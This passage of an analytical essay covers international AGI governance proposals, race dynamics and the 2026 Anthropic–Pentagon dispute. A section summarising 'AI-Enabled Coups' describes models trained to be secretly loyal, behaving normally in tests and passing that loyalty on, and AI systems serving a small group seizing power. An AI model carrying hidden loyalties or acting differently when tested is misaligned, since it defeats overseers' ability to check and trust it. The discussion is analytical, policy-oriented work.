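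With two teams, and µ and e both equal to 1, each team would win half the time if both took full precautions, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would win 59.5 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, and the teams stop cutting only when both are at 0.5. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.25, and neither can raise it by changing its own safety level alone. Going down to 0.4 would give 0.238, and going up to 0.6 would give 0.243. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and with five teams it would be 80 percent.

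If the two teams merge, the combined team wins whatever it does, so it has no reason to cut safety, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

A lone team's risk is zero in the model because any team is assumed to be completely safe if it is willing to be slow. If the best known precautions still left a 20 percent chance of disaster, a lone team would face that risk too. Merging is also only one of the remedies in the model. Two separate teams with an enmity of 0.5 would also take full precautions, so trust between rivals can reduce the risk as much as a merger.

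In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, or if each knows both teams' capabilities, because teams that know they are weak or closely matched take more risks. AI companies today publish test scores with every release, so they know roughly where they stand. Inspectors who told each country how close the other was could therefore make a race more dangerous, unless the inspections came with a limit on development.

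More teams can occasionally reduce the risk, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban

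*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international project to build advanced AI. A treaty would create the consortium, and its members would make all other advanced AI development illegal. The United States and China could both sponsor it, and every other country could join.

The consortium would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If it couldn't prove them safe, it would stop and wait for better methods. Its first products would be narrow systems for science and medicine, and member countries would share the discoveries. Any profits from general-purpose AI would come later.

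The member states would jointly support the consortium, but the proposal has no budget or voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, claims that MAGIC would put dangerous AI under the world's "democratic oversight", but this is hard to evaluate without those details. Iceland would have as much influence as India if each country had one vote, while the United States would probably dominate if votes depended on financial contributions.

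The model weights would stay in one heavily guarded facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, on machines cut off from the internet. Staff would undergo strict background checks, work in separate compartments, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Most member countries would never see the advanced research. Hausenloy and colleagues think these countries would join anyway for the economic benefits and added safety.

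To stop anyone outside the project from building advanced AI, members would ban all other training runs above 10^24 operations. Cloud companies would have to refuse such jobs, and countries would check one another's compliance. Countries that stayed out, or joined and broke the rules, would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

The limit now looks very low. Switzerland's public model, the larger Apertus, took almost seven times as many operations to train, so MAGIC would have made it illegal. Prelude 9B, at about half the limit, would have been allowed. A thousand H100 chips can reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about a month for roughly $1.4 million, so inspectors would have to watch many data centres that could not build anything near the frontier. Hausenloy and colleagues want to lower the limit further as training methods improve, which would give inspectors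 even more data centres to watch.

They also set aside whether governments would ever agree to this. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could ban large training runs at home and build a treaty from there.

### Intelsat: weighted votes and split weights

Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, prefers the precedent of Intelsat, an arrangement the United States has already accepted once. According to its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat began in 1964 as an international body that owned a global satellite network. Its members put in capital and received satellite service, technical information and a return on their money. Private companies built the satellites.

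The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes in Intelsat, based on estimated telephone traffic, and its share could never drop below 50.5 percent. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent from other members, so the United States had to win over some European members. For a few of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969.

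Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project founded by the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These countries were chosen because they already share intelligence or provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. China could join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI.

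The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agree not to compete, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent to other countries and to companies. Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would mean $520 billion from the United States and $150 billion from the other founders combined.

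Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model or changing the values it is trained to follow would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies that buy shares get no votes, so if they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, just over two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty that comes with the proposal leaves out the requirement for founders' agreement, so under that text the United States could in some circumstances make even these decisions alone.

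The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding country a part. Decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in case the American government tried to seize the project. Forethought isn't sure that splitting the weights is technically feasible. Splitting the weights would also protect them mainly in storage, because a data centre that serves customers needs a working copy of the model.

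Members would need permission for training runs above 10^27 operations, and would have to show that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. Non-members that accepted the same limit would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would be shut out of all AI-related trade.

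This limit has the opposite problem to MAGIC's. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of 10^27 operations, so the rule would not have applied to them. The project could lower the limit, but limiting computing power is a poor substitute for limiting what a model can do, and it becomes a worse one as methods improve.

Under Intelsat's temporary early agreement, the United States had control in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. From 1973, a permanent agreement capped its votes at 40 percent. Forethought's draft treaty includes a similar promise, with a deadline of 2045 or five years after the development of AGI, whichever comes first. That deadline is probably too late for the other founders, because a country that had controlled AGI for five years might not need to bargain with anyone. In Intelsat's case, other countries gained bargaining power as satellite technology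 spread to them.

A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project shared among countries could keep its technology from spreading. Intelsat's example does little to ease this concern, because its members had free access to its inventions.

### Open Global Investment: shares for anyone who can buy them

Nick Bostrom, one of the three people who developed the race model, has since proposed something much closer to the present arrangement. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes leaving development to private companies, without nationalizing any of them, and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy shares. There could be several companies or one favoured "AGI Corp".

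The company's board and shareholders would decide what to build, within safety rules set by the host government, probably the United States. Shares could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class, and the classes with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI. One country might be able to own up to 20 percent. Investors would provide the money, so no government would have to raise $520 billion.

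The company would keep the model weights, but it could place data centres in several countries so that no government could easily seize everything. Bostrom also wants the host government to promise not to nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it. Senator Sanders's plan to take half of every large AI company's stock would break that promise.

In the version with several companies, nothing would stop other developers from competing, and the race would continue much as it does now. In the single-company version, the government could deny competitors chips, subsidize the chosen company and let it buy its rivals. Limits on chip exports could also slow Chinese labs, but American law could not shut them down. Bostrom hopes that China would race less hard if it could own part of the winner.

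Bostrom argues that open shareholding would be fairer to the world than American nationalization. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when a few people own everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of humanity, shared an AI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Ownership would be extremely unequal either way, but a poor American would do better under nationalization and a rich Indian would do better under open shareholding.

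Wide ownership doesn't lead to wide control unless someone makes the founders give up their control, as Anthropic's stock market listing showed. The plan includes no way to make them do this.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a reader who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected that the plan legitimizes an enormous windfall for people who may have made extinction more likely. Bostrom answered that governments could still tax the gains, such as by taking an extra 10 percent of incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the rate stayed well short of confiscation. He also described the plan as a "dual veto", because a dangerous project would need the support of both the company and the government, while a nationalized one would need only the government's. This is an advantage over a state laboratory, but it helps much less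 if both the company and the government want to go faster.

### Ending one race and starting another

If the United States merged its labs into one project, they would stop racing each other, but the rivalry with China might get worse. Suppose that in the race model, six labs in two countries compete with a mild enmity of 0.25, and µ is still 1. When nobody knows the teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If the six labs merge into two national projects that regard each other's success as a catastrophe, the chance rises to 50 percent, even though there are fewer teams.

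*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would defeat its own purpose. The programme's advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, China and Russia would know that an American system could make their nuclear weapons useless, and they would have good reason to attack the data centres before it was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles. Without good security, rivals could keep up by stealing the system's weights, but preventing theft would give them more reason to attack.

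Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers for a country that gets past this one. First, AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for other countries to catch up or intervene, and such rapid improvement would also leave the least time to work out how to control it. Second, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could use it against their own country's institutions.

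They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both countries get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the other will too. Verification could therefore work even if it were far from perfect.

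The result depends on the 2, which is the value a country expects from winning the race alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think the winner would probably face a war, a runaway system or a coup. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would need 50 percent confidence that its rival would cooperate. Above 10, it would race whatever its rival did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who think their own engineers can control superintelligence will put a high value on winning alone. If superintelligence is dangerous, research that showed them how dangerous would therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections would.

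In another of their examples, a government thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If it fears both outcomes equally, it will go ahead. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

The argument also applies to some international projects. To China, Forethought's version would look much like an American project with allies, since the United States has most of the votes and China is not a founder. The promised profits and pledges about sovereignty might help, but a country cannot easily enforce promises made by another that has just gained a decisive military advantage. China could buy shares in Bostrom's AGI Corp, but it would face the same enforcement problem. MAGIC handles the problem best because it would include China from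 the start, but this also makes it the hardest to set up.

### Who would keep the only project in check?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, asks whether Western countries should merge their AI development even if China stays out. It compares the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

They expect less racing among Western labs, but perhaps not much less, because regulation could also slow the labs down and competition sometimes encourages safety. For example, companies examine each other's models for flaws and publish safety research partly to look more responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. By pooling its chips, the West could gain a longer lead and more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and voters who had been told the project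 existed to beat China might not tolerate a pause.

The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to protect them, but it would also be a much more attractive target. If it grew larger than all the separate labs combined, spies might have more buildings and employees to exploit.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident about how a single project would affect the distribution of power. They argue that competing companies have to sell their best models to keep up, which spreads the benefits, and that the companies' experts can expose one another's misconduct. A single project would face neither constraint. It would also be closer to the government, which would make it easier for a small group to use AI to take over the state. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralization would do more harm than good, and they say readers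 should not feel sure that it would be good.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an even greater concentration of power, in which the first project to build AGI gradually becomes a world government without anyone planning it. Forethought treats this as a reason for several democracies to share the project, since each would fear being pushed aside by the others and would insist on checks. This is a reasonable argument for preferring a coalition to a purely American project, but a weaker one for preferring it to the present arrangement, in which several companies and at least two great powers already limit each other.

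The checks also have to keep working after the project has built advanced AI. Encrypted weights and a foreign-controlled kill switch are better than a voting rule because they don't depend on the strongest member's goodwill. But that member would have years to look for a way around them, with the help of the most capable AI in the world.

A less drastic arrangement would limit the single project to the initial training of large models. Competing companies would adapt the models and sell them, and the project could not sell anything, lobby or use its AI for other purposes. This would remove the race to train larger models while keeping competition for customers. The arrangement would work only as long as most progress came from initial training. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, now contribute a good deal, and companies would keep racing to improve those.

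Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests restricting particular AI abilities instead of stages. An international project might control only the most dangerous kinds of AI, above all systems that can automate AI research, and leave everyone free to develop tools for forecasting or ethical deliberation. Companies would object less to this arrangement, but it would also give the project less power. It is doubtful that developers can separate these abilities, since a model that is good at programming and reasoning is already most of the way to being good at AI research.

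### A joint laboratory or a treaty with inspectors

Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe think a joint lab is a distraction. They believe governments might fund a new lab to try to catch up with the leading ones, but that it would do little for safety. They think a pause followed by a merger of all the leading labs would help, but that it won't happen because the heads of those labs are rivals who would refuse to work under one another. In their view, the world mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and more research won't supply either.

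They would start with a treaty that sets red lines, or things no developer may do, such as letting an AI system improve itself without human control. They would then create an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear facilities. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have called for a body like the IAEA, and China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a red line.

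The historical evidence for this order is mixed. Countries agreed in principle to protect the ozone layer before they settled the detailed controls of the Montreal Protocol, but the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it now helps enforce. An agency with modest duties can evidently come first and take on stronger ones when politics allows.

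The logical argument is stronger than the historical one. A joint laboratory reduces racing only if everyone else stops developing advanced AI, and only inspections can confirm that they have. MAGIC therefore needs a laboratory as well as everything that a treaty with inspectors needs. The designs differ mostly in what inspectors would have to find out.

| Design | What someone must verify | Main weakness |
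| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | No training run anywhere above 10^24 operations, and the location of advanced chips | Small clusters can break the limit |
| Intelsat for AGI | No unapproved run above 10^27 operations, and no secret copy of the weights | Efficient methods stay under the limit |
| Open Global Investment, one company | No unlicensed rival in the host country, and fair treatment of foreign shareholders | No inspections abroad |
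| Open Global Investment, several companies | Each company follows its host country's safety rules | The race continues |
| Treaty with red lines | No lab develops or uses a forbidden ability | Inspectors must test models inside the labs |

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections. They cite research that attributes the rarity of arms control to a conflict between openness and security, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see things that would help to attack it. The conflict is worst for technologies that look the same in civilian and military use and are part of everyday life. By that standard, AI in general is a very poor candidate for arms control, and they don't think a treaty covering all of it would work. A superintelligence project should be easier to inspect, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can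 see, and countries could keep their military AI in other buildings. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips would add to the evidence.

They acknowledge that inspection would be harder if algorithms improved, as they already have to some extent, or if training were spread over many sites. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, but not what it is being used for. Operators can train a new model at night in the same buildings they use to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would probably need meters on the chips or access to the operators' records, and companies and armies would resist either measure.

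A treaty that contained only prohibitions might also weaken over time. As training became cheaper, more countries could cheat, and those that had complied would have received nothing in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by promising help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. A joint laboratory could similarly reward members of an AI treaty with scientific discoveries and a say in future development. It could also train inspectors, who would otherwise have to learn about frontier AI from the companies they were inspecting.

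Timing may decide whether countries can agree on a joint project. After Congress passed the law that led to Intelsat, negotiators took two years to reach even a temporary agreement, even though they were mostly allies and the technology was fairly harmless. Forethought has sketched an emergency procedure in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI passed agreed thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties during the pause. A month is very short for that, but it would be more realistic if governments had already agreed on red lines and had inspectors at work. They could then include a joint laboratory in the negotiations.

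## Government control without ownership: Washington and Anthropic in 2026

An international AI project would work only if governments could make their own companies obey. In 2026 the US government found out how far it could control an AI company without owning it. Its methods, used mostly on Anthropic, included contract terms, a blacklist, a sudden limit on a new model and voluntary promises.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

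American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The relationship was good at first, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let military users do things ordinary customers could not, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

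In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude in place of its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon objected to a supplier adding limits beyond those in the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also claims that Anthropic wanted officials to call the company for permission for each exception. If so, the Pentagon had a point, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission.

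Relations worsened after American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had asked the defence contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

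On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential.

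Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on civilian work. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), this was the first such designation of an American company.

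The government did not behave as if it feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it.

### Two laws, two rulings

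Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures in that case on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had also abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still buy its AI elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

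The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job. On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

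Katsas is right that a buyer cannot fully inspect what training has put into a model, but that is true of every AI supplier's models, and the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

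The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive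 in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the company took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, and the dispute did not prevent a record stock market listing. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would probably have signed.

### Voluntary testing and the Fable 5 restriction

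While the lawsuits continued, the White House was working out how to test AI models before release. It withdrew one executive order in late May and then issued a slightly different version. The Cairo Review describes the result as a voluntary arrangement in which labs give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. Officials test the model under classified conditions and protect the company's secrets. The order rejects licensing, so a lab can in principle decline and release the model anyway, but several AI executives reportedly believe the government expects them to take part.

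The government soon went further than its own order in the dispute over Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Amazon, whose cloud business runs Anthropic's models, reportedly warned officials that users might be able to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The government then told Anthropic to restrict access but gave it no evidence or details of the flaw. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad measure.

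The restriction applied to foreign nationals. Anthropic said it could not reliably comply, so it shut off access for everyone, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Online services usually know where a customer is connecting from, but not the customer's nationality. Perhaps no one in government intended a complete shutdown. According to the same report's headline, OpenAI limited the early release of its new model to the United States.

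Anthropic later restored access. Epoch AI, a research group, published tests of Fable 5 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), and Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, in November. The Cairo Review could not identify who had the authority to delay or restrict a frontier model, a question that remained open, and noted that Amazon had acted almost as a regulator. Amazon is not neutral, because it owns part of Anthropic and sells its own AI.

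The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was a more orderly attempt at control. Companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with Trump on September 29, four days after Anthropic's defeat in the D.C. Circuit, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. The companies also choose their own auditors, and breaking the commitments would not be illegal.

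### Soft nationalization as a ladder

These events are examples of soft nationalization, or government control without ownership. A government can choose from many measures, combine them, and add stronger ones as its national security fears grow, with full ownership as a last resort. The table lists some of these measures, roughly from mildest to most intrusive.

| Measure | What the government gains | Nearest American example |
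| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | Knowledge of large training runs and safety tests | President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked |
| Testing | Access to a model before its release | The voluntary order of June 2026 |
| Release conditions | A say in who may use a model | The Fable 5 restriction |
| Contract terms | Freedom to use a model for any lawful purpose | The clause that Anthropic refused |
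| Priority access | First claim on a company's products | Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act |
| Control of management | Government directors or approval of executives | None at an AI lab, but the government did this at two mortgage companies in 2008 |

If the government used the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first, an AI lab short of chips might have to serve everyone else more slowly. Hegseth also wanted to use the law to remove Anthropic's restrictions, though it is unclear whether the law allows that. If the government then made Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, it would be deciding how the product behaves, which is most of what an owner could do.

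The blacklist doesn't belong on this ladder. It reduced the Pentagon's access to Claude, so it made sense mainly as a punishment or as a warning to other suppliers.

Washington has not moved step by step from milder to stronger measures, and its mildest measures have the clearest rules. Testing and auditing have written rules, but both are voluntary. The measures that forced Anthropic to act were improvised or relied on laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. The Cairo Review expects future disputes to produce more formal powers, especially if the military comes to depend on frontier models or China makes a breakthrough. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

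China reached a high level of control earlier and by a different route, which the Cairo Review calls "state steering". The government can direct private labs through cybersecurity reviews, data rules, informal instructions, and partnerships with state-owned companies. It is also telling state-owned companies to build more computing capacity and plans to buy and lease computing services, which gives labs another reason to follow its priorities. It avoids seizing labs partly because the best engineers might leave and the labs might become slow and bureaucratic. A lab that became indispensable and then resisted instructions on military or security matters could risk seizure, but the government would probably begin by tightening its licences and placing officials inside the company. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese labs are as deeply involved with the military as Anthropic and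 OpenAI are, so private ownership does not reliably indicate how close a lab is to the armed forces.

### Surveillance and censorship

Critics of public ownership fear that a government that owned frontier AI would use it to watch and manipulate its citizens. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warns that what he calls "Central Government AI" would have sweeping power over what people know, what they decide and how they behave. The R Street Institute quotes him in its case against nationalization.

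AI makes mass surveillance easier because it can read the information that governments have long been able to collect but lacked the staff to read. Suppose an agency wanted to read 7,500 words a day of messages, posts and purchase records for each of 342 million Americans. If each American's records took half an hour a day to read, this would take more than 20 million full-time analysts. A model with 70 billion weights could do it with about 55,000 H100 chips, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a public chatbot. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1 billion a year, or less than $3 per American.

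An agency could run a surveillance programme without owning an AI lab or contracting with one. It could download an open-weight model and rent the chips. Anthropic's refusal kept its better model out of such a programme but could not prevent one. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does, and American agencies can already buy a good deal of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The fear of surveillance is well founded, but the problem is mostly weak privacy law.

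The risk of censorship depends more on who controls the model. R Street argues that if officials helped run an AI company, they would politicize decisions about what a model may say and could penalize ideas they disliked. Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, adds that a government monopoly could distort the production of knowledge. Under a monopoly, users who suspected the state's model of leaving something out would have no other model to compare it with.

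R Street gives two examples of political pressure, only one of which involves ownership. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war with Iran, although the government owned no part of those broadcasters. He could pressure them because they depended on licences he had the power to take away. An AI company that needs federal contracts, or permission to release a model, is exposed to the same kind of pressure. Public ownership would make censorship easier and harder to detect, and a monopoly would make it much worse.

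### Military use

A state-owned lab would probably do whatever military work the government asked for, since the president could dismiss a director who refused. Some of its researchers might refuse to build autonomous weapons, but the government could replace them too.

Private ownership has not kept AI out of war either. Anthropic accepted nearly every military use, including offensive cyber operations, and has engineers working inside the National Security Agency. When it refused the remaining two, Hegseth told it that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal around the time of the break. A company's refusal limits what the military can do only if its competitors also refuse, or if its model is so much better that the military can't do without it. In the second case, the government has a strong reason to take over the company.

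The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument. Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the armed forces operate, and many socialists would say the same about how AI companies affect work or the economy. Anyone who wants elected governments to control AI has to accept that those governments may use it for things that Anthropic would refuse. The case for public control can't depend on who holds office, so it has to include limits that bind any government.

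### A small group with obedient AI

The most serious fear is that a few people could use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could let them do it without the help of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

A head of state could stage a coup by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. This route to a coup is the one most closely tied to the state, but the government wouldn't need to own a lab if it could buy the systems from suppliers that allow this use. An "all lawful uses" clause rules out a coup in theory, because a coup is illegal. In practice, the government's own lawyers would interpret the clause, and Anthropic says it cannot see what its military customers do.

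The second way is to train a model to be secretly loyal to someone. The model would behave normally in tests and later act for that person, and it might pass on the loyalty to models it helped to train. Those who run the training are best placed to do this, so a private chief executive could do it as easily as the director of a state laboratory. If the government bought the lab, the risk would remain but come from different insiders. The Pentagon's stated worry about Anthropic, that a supplier might build its own preferences into a model the military relied on, is a mild version of the same problem.

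Finally, a small group could have exclusive use of AI much more capable than anyone else's, for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. This has partly happened already, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos before anyone outside did, and then selected companies and agencies got access. These early users had good reasons for keeping it from the public, and nobody suspects them of planning a coup. But a longer lead with a stronger model would be more dangerous, especially if a single national project had no rivals.

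Only the first of these routes depends on the state, and it doesn't require state ownership. State ownership still increases the danger, because it brings together the people who command an army and the people who can train the models. At present, a president who wanted a disloyal AI would have to persuade or force a company to supply it, and the company could make the request public.

### Would the safeguards have held?

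Supporters of public ownership have proposed several safeguards to stop a government from abusing its AI. The dispute with Anthropic is a useful test of these safeguards because the government was under pressure, angry, and in a hurry.

One proposal is to give a public lab independent leaders, as central banks have. The response to Trump's order is discouraging for this proposal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are both meant to be independent of the White House, but the NRC rejected a request to use Claude the day after the order, and the SEC told its staff to remove it. These agencies might have resisted an order about something more important than software, such as nuclear safety or fraud. Still, they gave way to a social media post within days, and the leaders of a public AI lab would face much greater pressure.

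Courts did better, with Judge Lin blocking most of the measures within a month. The lawsuit also made public Michael's emails and the Pentagon's thin four-page justification. But Anthropic won because it is a private company with constitutional rights. A federal agency has no right to free speech against the government it belongs to, and usually cannot sue the president for overruling it. A public lab would need a substitute for this protection, such as a law that lets its staff, members of Congress or affected citizens sue. A public corporation with its own legal identity might also work.

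Congressional oversight was weaker. The 2010 law required Hegseth to explain the designation to congressional committees. His letters to them did not describe any milder measures that the Pentagon had considered, though the law allows a designation only if no milder measure is reasonably available. Notifying Congress is a poor safeguard if the decision takes effect anyway. Requiring Congress to approve a designation within 30 days would be stronger.

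*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company or hidden loyalty can control them. This would protect the state from a rogue supplier but do much less to protect the public from a government that abuses its power. A government with several suppliers can drop one that refuses its demands, as the Pentagon did. The recommendation would protect against both dangers only if every supplier had to enforce the same limits.

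Davidson and colleagues also want AI developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and want outside experts to check the models for secret loyalties. Training models to refuse is the most promising safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the misuse in time, but it would have failed the Pentagon's test. The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law to mean that a supplier's motive is irrelevant. A company that trained its model to refuse some military orders could therefore count as a supply chain risk if the Pentagon considered those orders legitimate. To protect such companies, Congress would have to state that refusing to break the law is not a defect. Even then, developers can't yet guarantee that a model will refuse the right orders and follow the rest.

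A public lab could have all of these safeguards, but most would need new laws, which could also apply to private labs.

### Binding rules without ownership

A law could have prevented the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If Congress had banned mass AI surveillance of Americans and required a human decision before a weapon kills someone, "all lawful uses" would have excluded mass surveillance and killing without a human decision, and Anthropic would have had nothing left to refuse. The same limits would apply to OpenAI and any public lab. Congress might instead allow some of these uses, which Anthropic would dislike, but voters would know who was responsible.

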